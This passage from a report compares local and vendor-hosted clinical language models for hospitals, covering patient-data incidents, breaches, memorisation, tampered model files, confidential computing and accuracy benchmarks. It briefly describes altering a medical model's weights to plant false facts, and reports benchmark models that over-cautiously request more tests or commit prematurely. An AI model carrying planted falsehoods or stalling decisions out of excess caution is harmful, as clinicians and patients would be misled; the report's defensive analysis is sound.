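| The same, offline | As for hospital hardware | As for hospital hardware; can suit secure environments for secondary use |
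| Any of these, for diagnosis or treatment | Outside device rules if it meets all four criteria; FDA does not intend to enforce them for some single recommendations; duties of hospitals that build their own tools are unsettled | Usually a device of class IIa or higher; a hospital's own tool needs certification or must meet the conditions of Article 5(5) |

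## Incidents and security research: what local hosting prevents

In 2026 Monument Health, a hospital group in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a free AI service that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. The hospital group had discovered that a physician had used the service for clinical decisions involving information from more than 100 patient records. Its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), which draws on reporting by the health news site STAT.

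OpenEvidence's contract terms help explain why a hospital might object. Under its May 2025 terms of use (OpenEvidence, 2025), a business associate agreement applies automatically when a care provider bound by HIPAA sends protected health information. The user confirms having every necessary consent, including the employer's, and is solely responsible for claims if that is false. The company may also sell data it collects from prompts, in a form that does not directly identify any individual.

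The agreement's weak point is that an employed physician who clicks "accept" does not normally have authority to sign for the hospital, which usually holds the HIPAA duties. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, a New England health system's notice to staff, warns that individual agreements do not cover the system's data. MaineHealth had tried to negotiate its own agreement but did not reach acceptable terms. A physician who owns her practice can accept the agreement on its behalf.

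OpenEvidence's own notices about HIPAA have been confusing. Its *Announcements* page dates its HIPAA compliance to April 2025, but in September 2025 the footer of its advertising policy page (OpenEvidence, 2024) still stated that users' inputs "are not covered by HIPAA".

### Whether blocking a tool stops its use

Monument's physician was using a very common tool. A study in JAMA counted 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians, fewer than the 650,000 active physician users the company claimed in May, according to STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. 'We're not crazy monsters'*. Treatment and patient management made up 33.1% of the physicians' queries, and diagnosis 13.9%. The study did not establish whether the answers were right or how often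 clinicians acted on them.

Anupam Jena, an internist studying 90 million of the queries, puts the share that concern clinical decisions higher, at about 60%. In these queries, a physician describes a patient and asks what to do, as Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports. The two figures probably differ because they use different categories. Many of these patient descriptions will contain no identifiers, and HIPAA does not restrict descriptions without them.

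The research also shows that OpenEvidence keeps queries for a long time, at least in some form. The JAMA study went back two and a half years, and in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a test from 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted. According to OpenEvidence's *Trust Center*, the company retains customer data under its agreement with the customer or its own policies. A hospital can negotiate the retention period much more easily than a single physician.

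A hospital can block a website on its own network, but a physician can still open it on a phone. OpenEvidence grew by going directly to clinicians instead of through hospital procurement, so a hospital's refusal to buy it did little to slow it. In a survey that the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer released in January 2026, about 40% of health workers and administrators knew of colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and just under a fifth had used one themselves. Some gave the lack of an approved alternative as a reason. Wolters Kluwer sells a competing product, and its survey doesn't measure the effect of a ban, which would require counts of unapproved use before and after. Still, a block without a replacement seems likely to move some of the use to where the hospital cannot see it.

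Other hospitals approved the same tool. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) put OpenEvidence inside its record system in March 2026, behind the hospital's own login. UTMB (2026) reports strong growth in users and queries since then. Cedars-Sinai (2026) announced a version that links answers to the patient's record. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that in December the company began offering every US health system a free institutional version, under an agreement that the institution itself signs.

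An institutional agreement solves the consent problem, but it can also increase how much patient data leaves the hospital. Six months after the Cedars-Sinai launch, over 60% of queries there drew on the patient's record. Because drug and device advertising pays for the core product, a hospital should check whether its agreement prohibits the sale of prompt data.

A local model would have kept those 100 records in the building only if the physician had chosen to use it. If a hospital installs a slow or weak model, its staff may keep using the public one.

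### What AI vendors have kept and lost

A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete prompts. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in a copyright case unrelated to medicine. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts the publishers had flagged, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations.

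The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with a zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* names the same two services as eligible for patient data, though OpenAI can add others. The order therefore did not affect a hospital that used only those services, but it did cover any case a physician pasted into a personal account. Zero retention gives firmer protection than ChatGPT Enterprise.

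Vendors have also exposed data through poor security. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, some with users' chat histories, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. The leak affected people who used DeepSeek's own service, but not hospitals running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, because those copies sent nothing to that database.

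The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic was more limited. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not reach model weights, source code or conversations. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* also reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the terms of the company's bug-bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. For a hospital customer, the most likely harm from such a leak is a convincing fake email to the staff who manage its account.

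Interception on the way to the vendor is a smaller worry because encryption hides the text, but an eavesdropper could still guess the topic. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak that does this using the size and timing of the encrypted packets as the answer streams back. Several vendors have since added random padding to their answers.

### Breaches inside hospitals

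A hospital that keeps its prompts on its own servers relies on its own security, and hospitals have a poor security record. HHS counted more than 167 million people affected by large health-data breaches in 2023. A 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, affected about 192.7 million. Those totals include breaches at insurers and contractors, but hospitals have also had very large breaches. Ascension, a hospital chain, notified about 5.6 million people after a ransomware attack in May 2024, and Yale New Haven Health notified about 5.5 million after an intrusion in March 2025.

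Ransomware attacks on US health organisations rose 64% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to a count by the research company Comparitech, reported by Becker's Hospital Review. This more recent figure supports the same conclusion but is less reliable, because the count includes unverified claims by criminals.

None of the vendor incidents above exposed medical records on a scale close to this. That is partly because hospitals hold far more records and AI vendors have only recently begun to receive them, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether hospitals or vendors are safer per record held.

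In the Ascension and Yale New Haven breaches, attackers got personal data from ordinary machines around the main record system. Ascension found that the attackers had taken files from seven of its roughly 25,000 servers, and Yale New Haven said the attackers there had not entered its electronic record system. A local model server is another such machine. If it logs every prompt along with the retrieved documents, it soon holds a second collection of patient records, possibly with weaker access controls than the first.

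Outsiders can use some self-hosted model servers without breaking in. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default and does not ask for a password. An administrator can change one setting to let colleagues use it, but then anyone who can reach the machine over the network can use the model too. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama machines in 130 countries that were reachable from the public internet. Many were on home connections, and the count does not show how many belonged to hospitals. An outsider who finds an exposed server can use its computing power, and can also retrieve patient documents if the hospital has left its retrieval software equally open. A firewall and a login page in front of the model would prevent this, but someone at the hospital has to set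 them up and keep the software patched.

### Models that memorise patient notes

Fine-tuning creates a risk that running a downloaded model unchanged does not. If the model is trained on an unusual passage several times, it can come to predict each next word with near certainty, and it will then reproduce the passage when someone types its beginning. Clinical notes are prone to this because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so the same sentences about a patient may appear dozens of times.

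The standard test for memorisation gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) required an exact match of 50 tokens and found that a general model of 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation rose with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage was repeated in the training data.

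Medical models appear to memorise more of their training data than general models do. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models trained further on medical texts, benchmark questions and more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven. They found memorisation with all three kinds of data, at higher rates than earlier work had reported for general models. Some of the memorised text is useful, such as the wording of a guideline, and some is boilerplate, but text about a patient is harmful.

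It is less clear how easily an outsider could exploit this. When Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on hospital notes, simple probing failed to recover meaningful links between patients and their conditions. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on coded hospital records and found that leakage increased with how much the attacker already knew about the patient. A model that produces a sensitive diagnosis from a name and an age is more worrying than one that first needs a dozen dated laboratory results, because an attacker who has those results probably already has access to the chart.

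A hospital can lower the risk by removing identifiers and duplicate passages before training and by making fewer passes over the data. It can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the parameters and adds random noise, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It should still guard the fine-tuned file as it would the notes. Retrieval avoids the problem because the records stay in a database, where the hospital can control who sees which patient's records and can delete an entry, whereas nobody can reliably delete one patient's data from a trained model.

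### Tampered model files

A hospital that downloads a model also has to trust the file. Some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with potentially malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and basic labels, so loading a safetensors file doesn't run code hidden in it.

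The model's weights can still be faulty. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false biomedical facts in a model by altering about 1.1% of its weights, while its performance on other tasks stayed much the same. A hospital that tested the altered model on a general examination could easily miss the change. Checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint against the one the developer publishes would detect changes made after release, but not faults that were already there. Proprietary models can have such faults too, but their vendors are responsible for protecting the files.

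### Threats under local and offline operation

The table compares running a model on the hospital's own hardware with using a vendor's API under contract. It covers the text clinicians send to the model and the files the model needs.

| Threat | Local, connected | Offline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor retention | Removed | Removed | The developer never receives the prompts; the hospital's own logs remain |
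| Interception | Reduced | Removed outside the institution | Prompts stay on the internal network unless a connected tool sends them out |
| Legal demand abroad | Removed, if no foreign company runs the machine or its backups | Removed, on the same condition | No foreign vendor holds the text |
| Staff misuse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Staff can still open a public chatbot or look up patients they are not treating |
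| Intrusion into the vendor's network | Removed | Removed | The vendor has no patient text to steal |
| Intrusion into the hospital's network | Added | Mostly unchanged | A connected model server is a new target; an isolated one is hard to reach, but the main records stay where they were |
| Memorised records | Added if the hospital fine-tunes on notes | Added if the hospital fine-tunes on notes | Isolation limits who can question the model |
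| Tampered model files | Added | Added | Isolation stops malicious code from sending data out, but it does not correct altered answers |

Local hosting does not prevent legal demands on the hospital itself. KFF Health News (2026) reported in July that a small federal product-safety agency was demanding identifiable records of all emergency-room patients from some of the largest US health systems. The agency could make that demand regardless of where a hospital ran its language model.

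Running a model offline removes more threats than running it on a connected local server, but it also rules out live literature searches and makes software updates harder. The choice depends on the records. A research team working with psychiatric notes has more reason to accept these limits than a ward that wants help drafting letters.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is an option between trusting a cloud company and owning the machine. The processor sets aside a protected area that the cloud company's administrators cannot read, and encrypts that area's memory with keys that never leave the chip. Nvidia's H100 brought this method to the graphics processors that run large models.

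Before sending a prompt, the hospital's software requires proof of what the remote machine is running, a step called attestation. The machine's chip uses a key certified by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches the version the hospital expects, the two sides agree on an encryption key and the hospital sends the encrypted prompt. The prompt is decrypted only inside the protected area, where the model processes it as readable text.

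In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics card.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that writes prompts to a log outside the protected area can still pass the check, so the hospital or an auditor it trusts has to examine the code. The method also does not protect against a physician who misuses the tool or an intruder on the hospital's side of the connection. The hospital still needs a business associate agreement with the cloud company.

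In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential-computing hardware that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use such keys to fake the proof that Nvidia's protection was switched on. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks of this kind among those their products are meant to stop. Confidential computing therefore gives a hospital a good deal of protection against remote hackers or a curious administrator, but less against the company running the data centre, which has physical access to the servers.

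Proprietary models usually run only on computers that the vendor or a cloud partner controls, but since 2025 Google has sold Gemini for use on machines in a customer's own data centre, including ones with no outside connection. Google relies on confidential computing to keep the customer from copying the weights. A hospital that can afford the hardware could use a proprietary model and keep its prompts on site, although it could not inspect the weights and would depend on Google for new versions.

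## Accuracy on published cases and examination questions

Running a model locally usually means running a smaller or older one, so a hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would give up. Most of the published evidence comes from written cases. A researcher removes the diagnosis from a case and gives the rest to each model. The model picks an answer from a list or writes its own list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis). Physicians, a simple program or another language model then mark the answers.

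Examination questions are the easiest test of accuracy to run, but they no longer separate the best models. In September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) states that near-perfect exam scores poorly reflect clinical practice. Researchers still rely heavily on such questions. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

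### Early claims of parity

Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) made an influential claim in JAMA Health Forum that an open-weight model had caught up with proprietary ones. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) on 70 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that had appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine. It compared Llama's answers with those GPT-4 had given to the same cases in an earlier study. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 49 cases (70%) and GPT-4's in 45 (64%). Llama put the right diagnosis first in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 37%.

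The marking rule matters a great deal. GPT-4 received full marks for a case of neurosyphilis although syphilis was tenth on its list of twelve, which would not help a busy physician much. The two physicians who marked the lists initially gave different scores to 34% of GPT-4's lists and 22% of Llama's, then settled on a score by discussion. A lead of four cases is small compared with that disagreement. The result still mattered to hospitals because it suggested that a downloadable model could match a well-known proprietary one, although Llama's 405 billion parameters take about 200 GB of memory even at 4 bits each.

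Sandmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Nature Medicine the same year, finding that DeepSeek's open-weight models did as well as GPT-4o and a Gemini model, and sometimes better. According to Munim and colleagues, who later reused the material, it covered 125 patients from internal medicine, neurology, surgery, gynaecology and paediatrics, and experts scored the proposed diagnoses and treatments from 1 to 5.

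A much larger test was less favourable to open-weight models. In *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used 1,933 cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's case library, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions. GPT-4o scored 79.6% and the best open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, scored 73.2%. The team used Llama 3 70B to mark the answers, including its own, and its marking matched the radiologists' on 88% of a sample. They widened the margins of error to allow for marking errors, but this would not remove any bias towards its own answers.

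*Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the comparisons differ. Two thoracic surgeons rated recommendations for 80 complex patients from a private hospital database in Guangzhou without knowing which model had written them. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.19 out of 5, OpenAI's o1 4.15, GPT-4o 3.76, Llama 3 70B 2.86 and Llama 3 8B 2.70. Google's proprietary Gemini averaged 2.96, so whether a model is open or proprietary cannot explain the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 probably did better than the Llamas partly because it has nearly ten times as many parameters as the larger one and, like o1, works through a problem at length before answering. The surgeons found false or unsupported statements in 8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 6% of o1's, against 16% to 31% for Gemini and the two Llamas.

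### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most hospitals can't run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, so Munim and colleagues' 2026 results are more useful to them. The first test used 207 Eurorad cases published in 2025. Each model received the patient's history, a written description of the images and a list of possible diagnoses, and had to copy one diagnosis from the list. It answered every case three times, and the majority answer counted. The second test used 130 multiple-choice ophthalmology questions, 91 of them about management.

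| Model | Weights | Radiology diagnosis (95% interval) | Ophthalmology management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 91.8% (87.2–94.8) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 89.4% (84.4–92.9) | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned | Open | 87.9% (82.8–91.7) | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 86.5% (81.1–90.5) | 69.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | Open | 86.5% (81.1–90.5) | Not tested |
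| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 84.5% (79.0–88.8) | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 84.1% (78.5–88.4) | 70.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.1% (77.4–87.6) | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 81.6% (75.8–86.3) | 73.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 80.7% (74.8–85.5) | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 80.2% (74.2–85.1) | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 76.3% (70.1–81.6) | 64.8% |

The two strongest proprietary models scored highest on radiology, but GPT-5-mini, a smaller proprietary model, scored below Gemma 4 31B. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose with size. Across families, newer design seems to matter more than size, since Gemma scored five points above DeepSeek-R1, which has over twenty times as many parameters. Munim and colleagues estimate that Gemma needs about 18 GB of memory at 4 bits. But they ran the unmodified open models on cloud providers' servers, so the scores do not show how well a 4-bit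 copy would do on a hospital's own graphics card.

All of these models had an advantage over a physician with a new scan. They received the image findings as text, so a radiologist had already noticed the abnormality and described it in suitable terms. Kim and colleagues point out that Eurorad's contributors write their descriptions knowing the diagnosis, which may steer a model towards it. The list of possible diagnoses also always contained the right answer. A model that has to choose from a list of plausible diagnoses will mostly make plausible errors, which weakens the case for taking some reassurance, as Munim and colleagues do, from the finding that 87% of the errors were plausible alternatives. Even with the list, the 9B and 27B Qwen models each gave seven answers that were not on it or were unrelated to the case.

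Both smaller models scored higher after the team fine-tuned them on 1,895 older Eurorad cases, each with a worked explanation written by a larger model from the same family. Training may not account for all of gpt-oss-20b's gain, because the fine-tuned version took a majority vote over 13 attempts per case, while the original had three. Qwen3.5-35B gained 3.8 points. The two cases that only the fine-tuned Qwen solved closely resembled cases in its training set, so a hospital would probably see less benefit for patients unlike those in its own archive. General medical training may not help at all. In Kim and colleagues' test, a medical version of Llama 3 70B called OpenBioLLM scored 62.5%, almost 11 points below the ordinary Llama.

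On ophthalmology management questions, no model scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, which got 74.7%. It answered only two more of the 91 questions correctly than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did. Questions had up to six correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set, so one that named three of four suitable treatments scored zero. That rule probably explains part of the drop in accuracy from diagnosis to management. Models did worst on retinal disease, where none answered more than three of the eight questions correctly.

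### Cancer treatment and knowing when to wait

Treatment decisions also test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer decisions, 1,586 from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer. A program with fixed rules marked the answers, and two oncologists who reviewed a sample agreed with its marking 93% of the time.

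Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model, scored highest on the guideline decisions, with 37.2% correct. The open-weight GLM-5.1 came second with 32.5%, a statistically clear gap, at less than a fifth of the API cost. Four more models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 30.2% and 32.2%, too close to GLM-5.1 to tell apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on Munim and colleagues' radiology cases, came last with 15.8%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.0%. A hospital that chose Gemini for cancer treatment because of its radiology score, or accepted the upgrade without testing it, could have made a serious mistake.

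Zhang and colleagues class five of the nine models as open-weight. One of the five is Qwen 3.6-Plus, but Alibaba has tended to use "Plus" names for models it offers as a paid service, so a hospital should check that the weights are available before planning to run it locally.

The study also counted hard failures, in which a model commits to a treatment when the guideline calls for more information, or before confirming that the patient is eligible. The hard-failure rate was 20.6% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other seven models, including all five open-weight models, ranged from 4.2% to 7.7%. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower rates as a safety advantage of open-weight models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had low rates, so the gap looks more like a difference in how readily a model commits to a treatment.

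The seven cautious models chose to act, or to move the patient to another pathway, in 5% to 9% of decisions, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hard failures rise roughly in proportion to these percentages, so the cautious models may be making such choices less often without choosing any better when they do. A model that always asked for another test would have no hard failures and would do well on this benchmark, because about 84% of the guideline decisions call for more information.

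Excessive caution also leads to wrong answers. When the right answer was to move the patient to a different section of the guideline, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 14.0%, and none of the open-weight models exceeded 2.2%. Some cautious models named the correct next step in their reasoning but did not choose it, which happened with Qwen 3.6-Plus in 9.1% of items.

GLM-5.1 did best on the colorectal cases, scoring 0.338 for matching the treating physicians' drugs, against 0.280 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are weaker evidence because the physicians' choice was not necessarily the best one and journals tend to publish unusual treatments. Claude recommended at least one drug that the answer key ruled out in 6.0% of the colorectal cases, the highest rate among the nine models. No model gave the correct answer for 42% of all 2,005 decisions, so switching between open and proprietary models would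 not help a hospital with those decisions.

### HealthBench and other recent tests

Many clinical questions have no single right answer. OpenAI's HealthBench is meant to measure the quality of advice in 5,000 conversations. *Introducing HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as advising urgent care or avoiding a false statement, and assigned points to them. A grading model then checks each answer against the criteria. A newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research.

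The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) compared KMed, a medical model with 31 billion parameters, with much larger models. On HealthBench Hard, a subset that is difficult for frontier models, KMed scored higher than every proprietary model tested. The best of these, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, scored 42.26 out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, KMed scored 59.18 and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the general open-weight models, scored 52.90.

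KMed did much worse on diagnosis. It trailed the proprietary models by about 10 to 11 points on the JAMA Clinical Challenge, which asks for the diagnosis or next step in published cases, and by about 5 points on questions from specialist board exams. Gemma 4 31B, a general model of the same size, trailed by similar margins. One explanation is that a small model can learn to give complete, careful advice more easily than it can store facts about rare diseases. Developers can also train towards a public scoring scheme. According to the same report, the makers of another medical model, Cura 1T, used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data. A high HealthBench score is therefore better evidence for a tool that drafts advice than for one that suggests diagnoses.

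Two other 2026 tests use newer models, but they concern research evidence, not patients. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict or reproduce the results of 25 biomedical studies that appeared after their training data ended. Working from memory, open-weight models averaged 26% and proprietary ones 40%. With the study data and analysis tools, the averages rose to 70% and 89%. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7%, GLM-5.3 81.3%, and Qwen3.8 27B, the open model most likely to fit on one card, 56.0%. But GPT-6 Luna, also proprietary, scored 74.7%, slightly less than the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

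The gap was narrower in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), which compares models' conclusions with those of 185 recent Cochrane reviews, systematic summaries of medical research. The score combines the share of a model's statements that are correct with the share of the reviewers' findings that the model recovers. GPT-6.1 Sol, a proprietary model, was well ahead at 0.411. Claude Opus 5.5, also proprietary, scored 0.312, about level with the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.324) and Kimi K3 (0.323).

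### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Researchers often report no significant difference between two models and then call them comparable. A significance test measures how easily a gap at least as large as the observed one could arise by chance if the models were equally good. With few cases, chance alone can easily produce a large gap, so a small study will often find no significant difference even when one model is better.

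*DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final diagnosis in 35% of cases and GPT-4 in 39%, which was not a significant difference. But DeepSeek-R1's list of possible diagnoses included the right one significantly less often, in 48% of cases against 64% for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's longer lists may explain this, but a longer list should make it easier to include the right answer. The two models were therefore not comparable for a physician who wants a reminder of what else to consider.

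Munim and colleagues' radiology results have the same problem in a milder form. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, is 84.4% to 92.9% for GPT-5.1 and 82.8% to 91.7% for the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B. The intervals largely overlap, and the test found no significant difference. If one model was right and the other wrong in 10% of the cases, the data would fit Qwen being anywhere from about 3 points better to almost 6 points worse.

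Two models can also differ in accuracy when their intervals overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval starts at 87.2% and gpt-oss-120b's ends at 87.6%, but a gap as large as their 8.7 points would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such studies, even if each model had answered a different set of 207 cases.

A hospital that wants to replace a proprietary model with a local one should ask for non-inferiority, which means evidence that the local model is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose both models are right 90% of the time and the hospital accepts a margin of 3 percentage points. The number of cases per model is then:

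n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the chance of accepting a model that is really 3 points worse to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of accepting a model that is equally good. The term 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, is the per-case variance of the difference in accuracy when the two models answer different sets of cases.

The hospital can save effort by giving both models the same cases. Only cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. If these make up 10% of cases, 0.10 replaces 0.18 in the formula and about 870 shared cases are enough. If the models' errors were completely unrelated, these would make up 18% of cases, and the hospital would again need 1,570.

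| Cases where only one model is right | Shared cases needed, 3-point margin | Shared cases needed, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 440 | About 160 |
| 10% | About 870 | About 310 |
| 18% | About 1,570 | About 570 |

These figures assume that the models are equally accurate. If the local model is 1 point worse, which the hospital would accept, the hospital needs about 1,960 shared cases instead of 870 to give it the same chance of passing. With 10% disagreement, 207 cases are enough only for a margin of about 6 points. Even 3 points is a generous margin for diagnosis, because it would allow 130 wrong answers per thousand patients instead of 100.

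### Leaked cases and altered questions

Researchers have to check indirectly whether a model saw a published case during training and remembers the answer. Buckley and colleagues tested Llama on 22 cases published after its training data ended. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 16 of them (73%), about the same rate as for earlier cases. That is reassuring, but 22 cases are too few to detect a modest effect of memorization.

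Kim and colleagues tested models on 60 private brain MRI cases. GPT-4o scored 76.7% and Llama 3 70B 71.7%, both close to their Eurorad results. A neuroradiologist scored 83.3%. The older Llama 2 70B fell from 47.8% on Eurorad to 31.7% on the private cases, which might mean that Eurorad cases had leaked into its training data, or might mean only that it was worse at brain imaging.

Munim and colleagues used only cases from 2025 and state that every model's training data ended earlier. However, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, and outsiders cannot confirm what their developers trained them on. Either kind of model could look better than it is if the test cases were in its training data, so a test on public cases may overstate or understate the gap between them. Private cases are safer to test on, provided the hospital does not send them to a service that may train on them.

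Small changes to a question's format can also change a model's score. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in medical questions with "none of the other answers". The patient and the medical reasoning stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. This suggests that a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model would do without a list. It does not prove that the models had memorised the answers, because rejecting every listed option is harder than recognising a familiar one.

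*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 15 languages using a similar change, nonsensical questions, and misleading hints such as a claim that many clinicians now prefer a wrong option. Google's Gemini models did best on these tests, DeepSeek-R1 was among the stronger open-weight models, and models with extra medical training generally did worse than large general ones. The team also told models to abstain when unsure. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini did so in 91% of the relevant cases in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but in only 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. A clinic that works in one of those languages should not rely on an English test of a small model.

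The language of a test can also favour open-weight models. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* used the Chinese national medical licensing exam. DeepSeek-R1 answered 98% of the diagnosis questions and 92% of the treatment questions correctly, compared with 78% to 81% and 67% to 68% for the OpenAI models. DeepSeek may have trained on more Chinese medical text, or on copies of the questions, and neither advantage would help a hospital in Brussels much.

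### Comparisons that date quickly

When Buckley and colleagues published their comparison, GPT-4 had been available for two years and OpenAI had already released stronger models. They showed that an open-weight model had reached GPT-4's level on these cases, but not that it matched the best proprietary model a hospital could buy. Munim and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5.1 is also out of date, because OpenAI now offers the GPT-6 models. Handler notes that many of the studies in Stanford and Harvard's 2026 review of clinical AI tested models that newer ones had since replaced.

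Open-weight models change just as quickly. In *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, Hughes (2026) reports that Google released MedGemma 2, an open model it trained to interpret health records and medical literature, in early December 2026. None of the comparisons above includes it. Older tests can still help show whether a particular model is accurate enough for a particular task. If gpt-oss-20b was accurate enough for a task in 2026, the release of a better proprietary model does not make it less accurate, although it may make gpt-oss-20b harder to justify using. A hospital that keeps a private set of test cases can test each new model on them without waiting for a published comparison.

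## Accuracy in simulated consultations

A published case gives the model all the important findings at once. A physician starts with little more than the patient's complaint, such as fever and weight loss, and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, turned examination questions into step-by-step consultations and found that accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (2026) describes older tests as having a fixed input and a single response. Such tests cannot show whether a model would have ordered the right scan.

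### How the simulations work

One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The doctor model is an agent, meaning that it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Most researchers base the patients on de-identified records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers et al., 2026) introduces a system of this kind called MIRA. The patient model receives the history from a real patient's notes and answers only from that. The doctor model can question the patient, ask for examination findings, and order blood tests, cultures and scans. It receives the results as text, and can also prescribe drugs and request operations. It then gives a final diagnosis, which the researchers compare with the hospital's discharge diagnosis.

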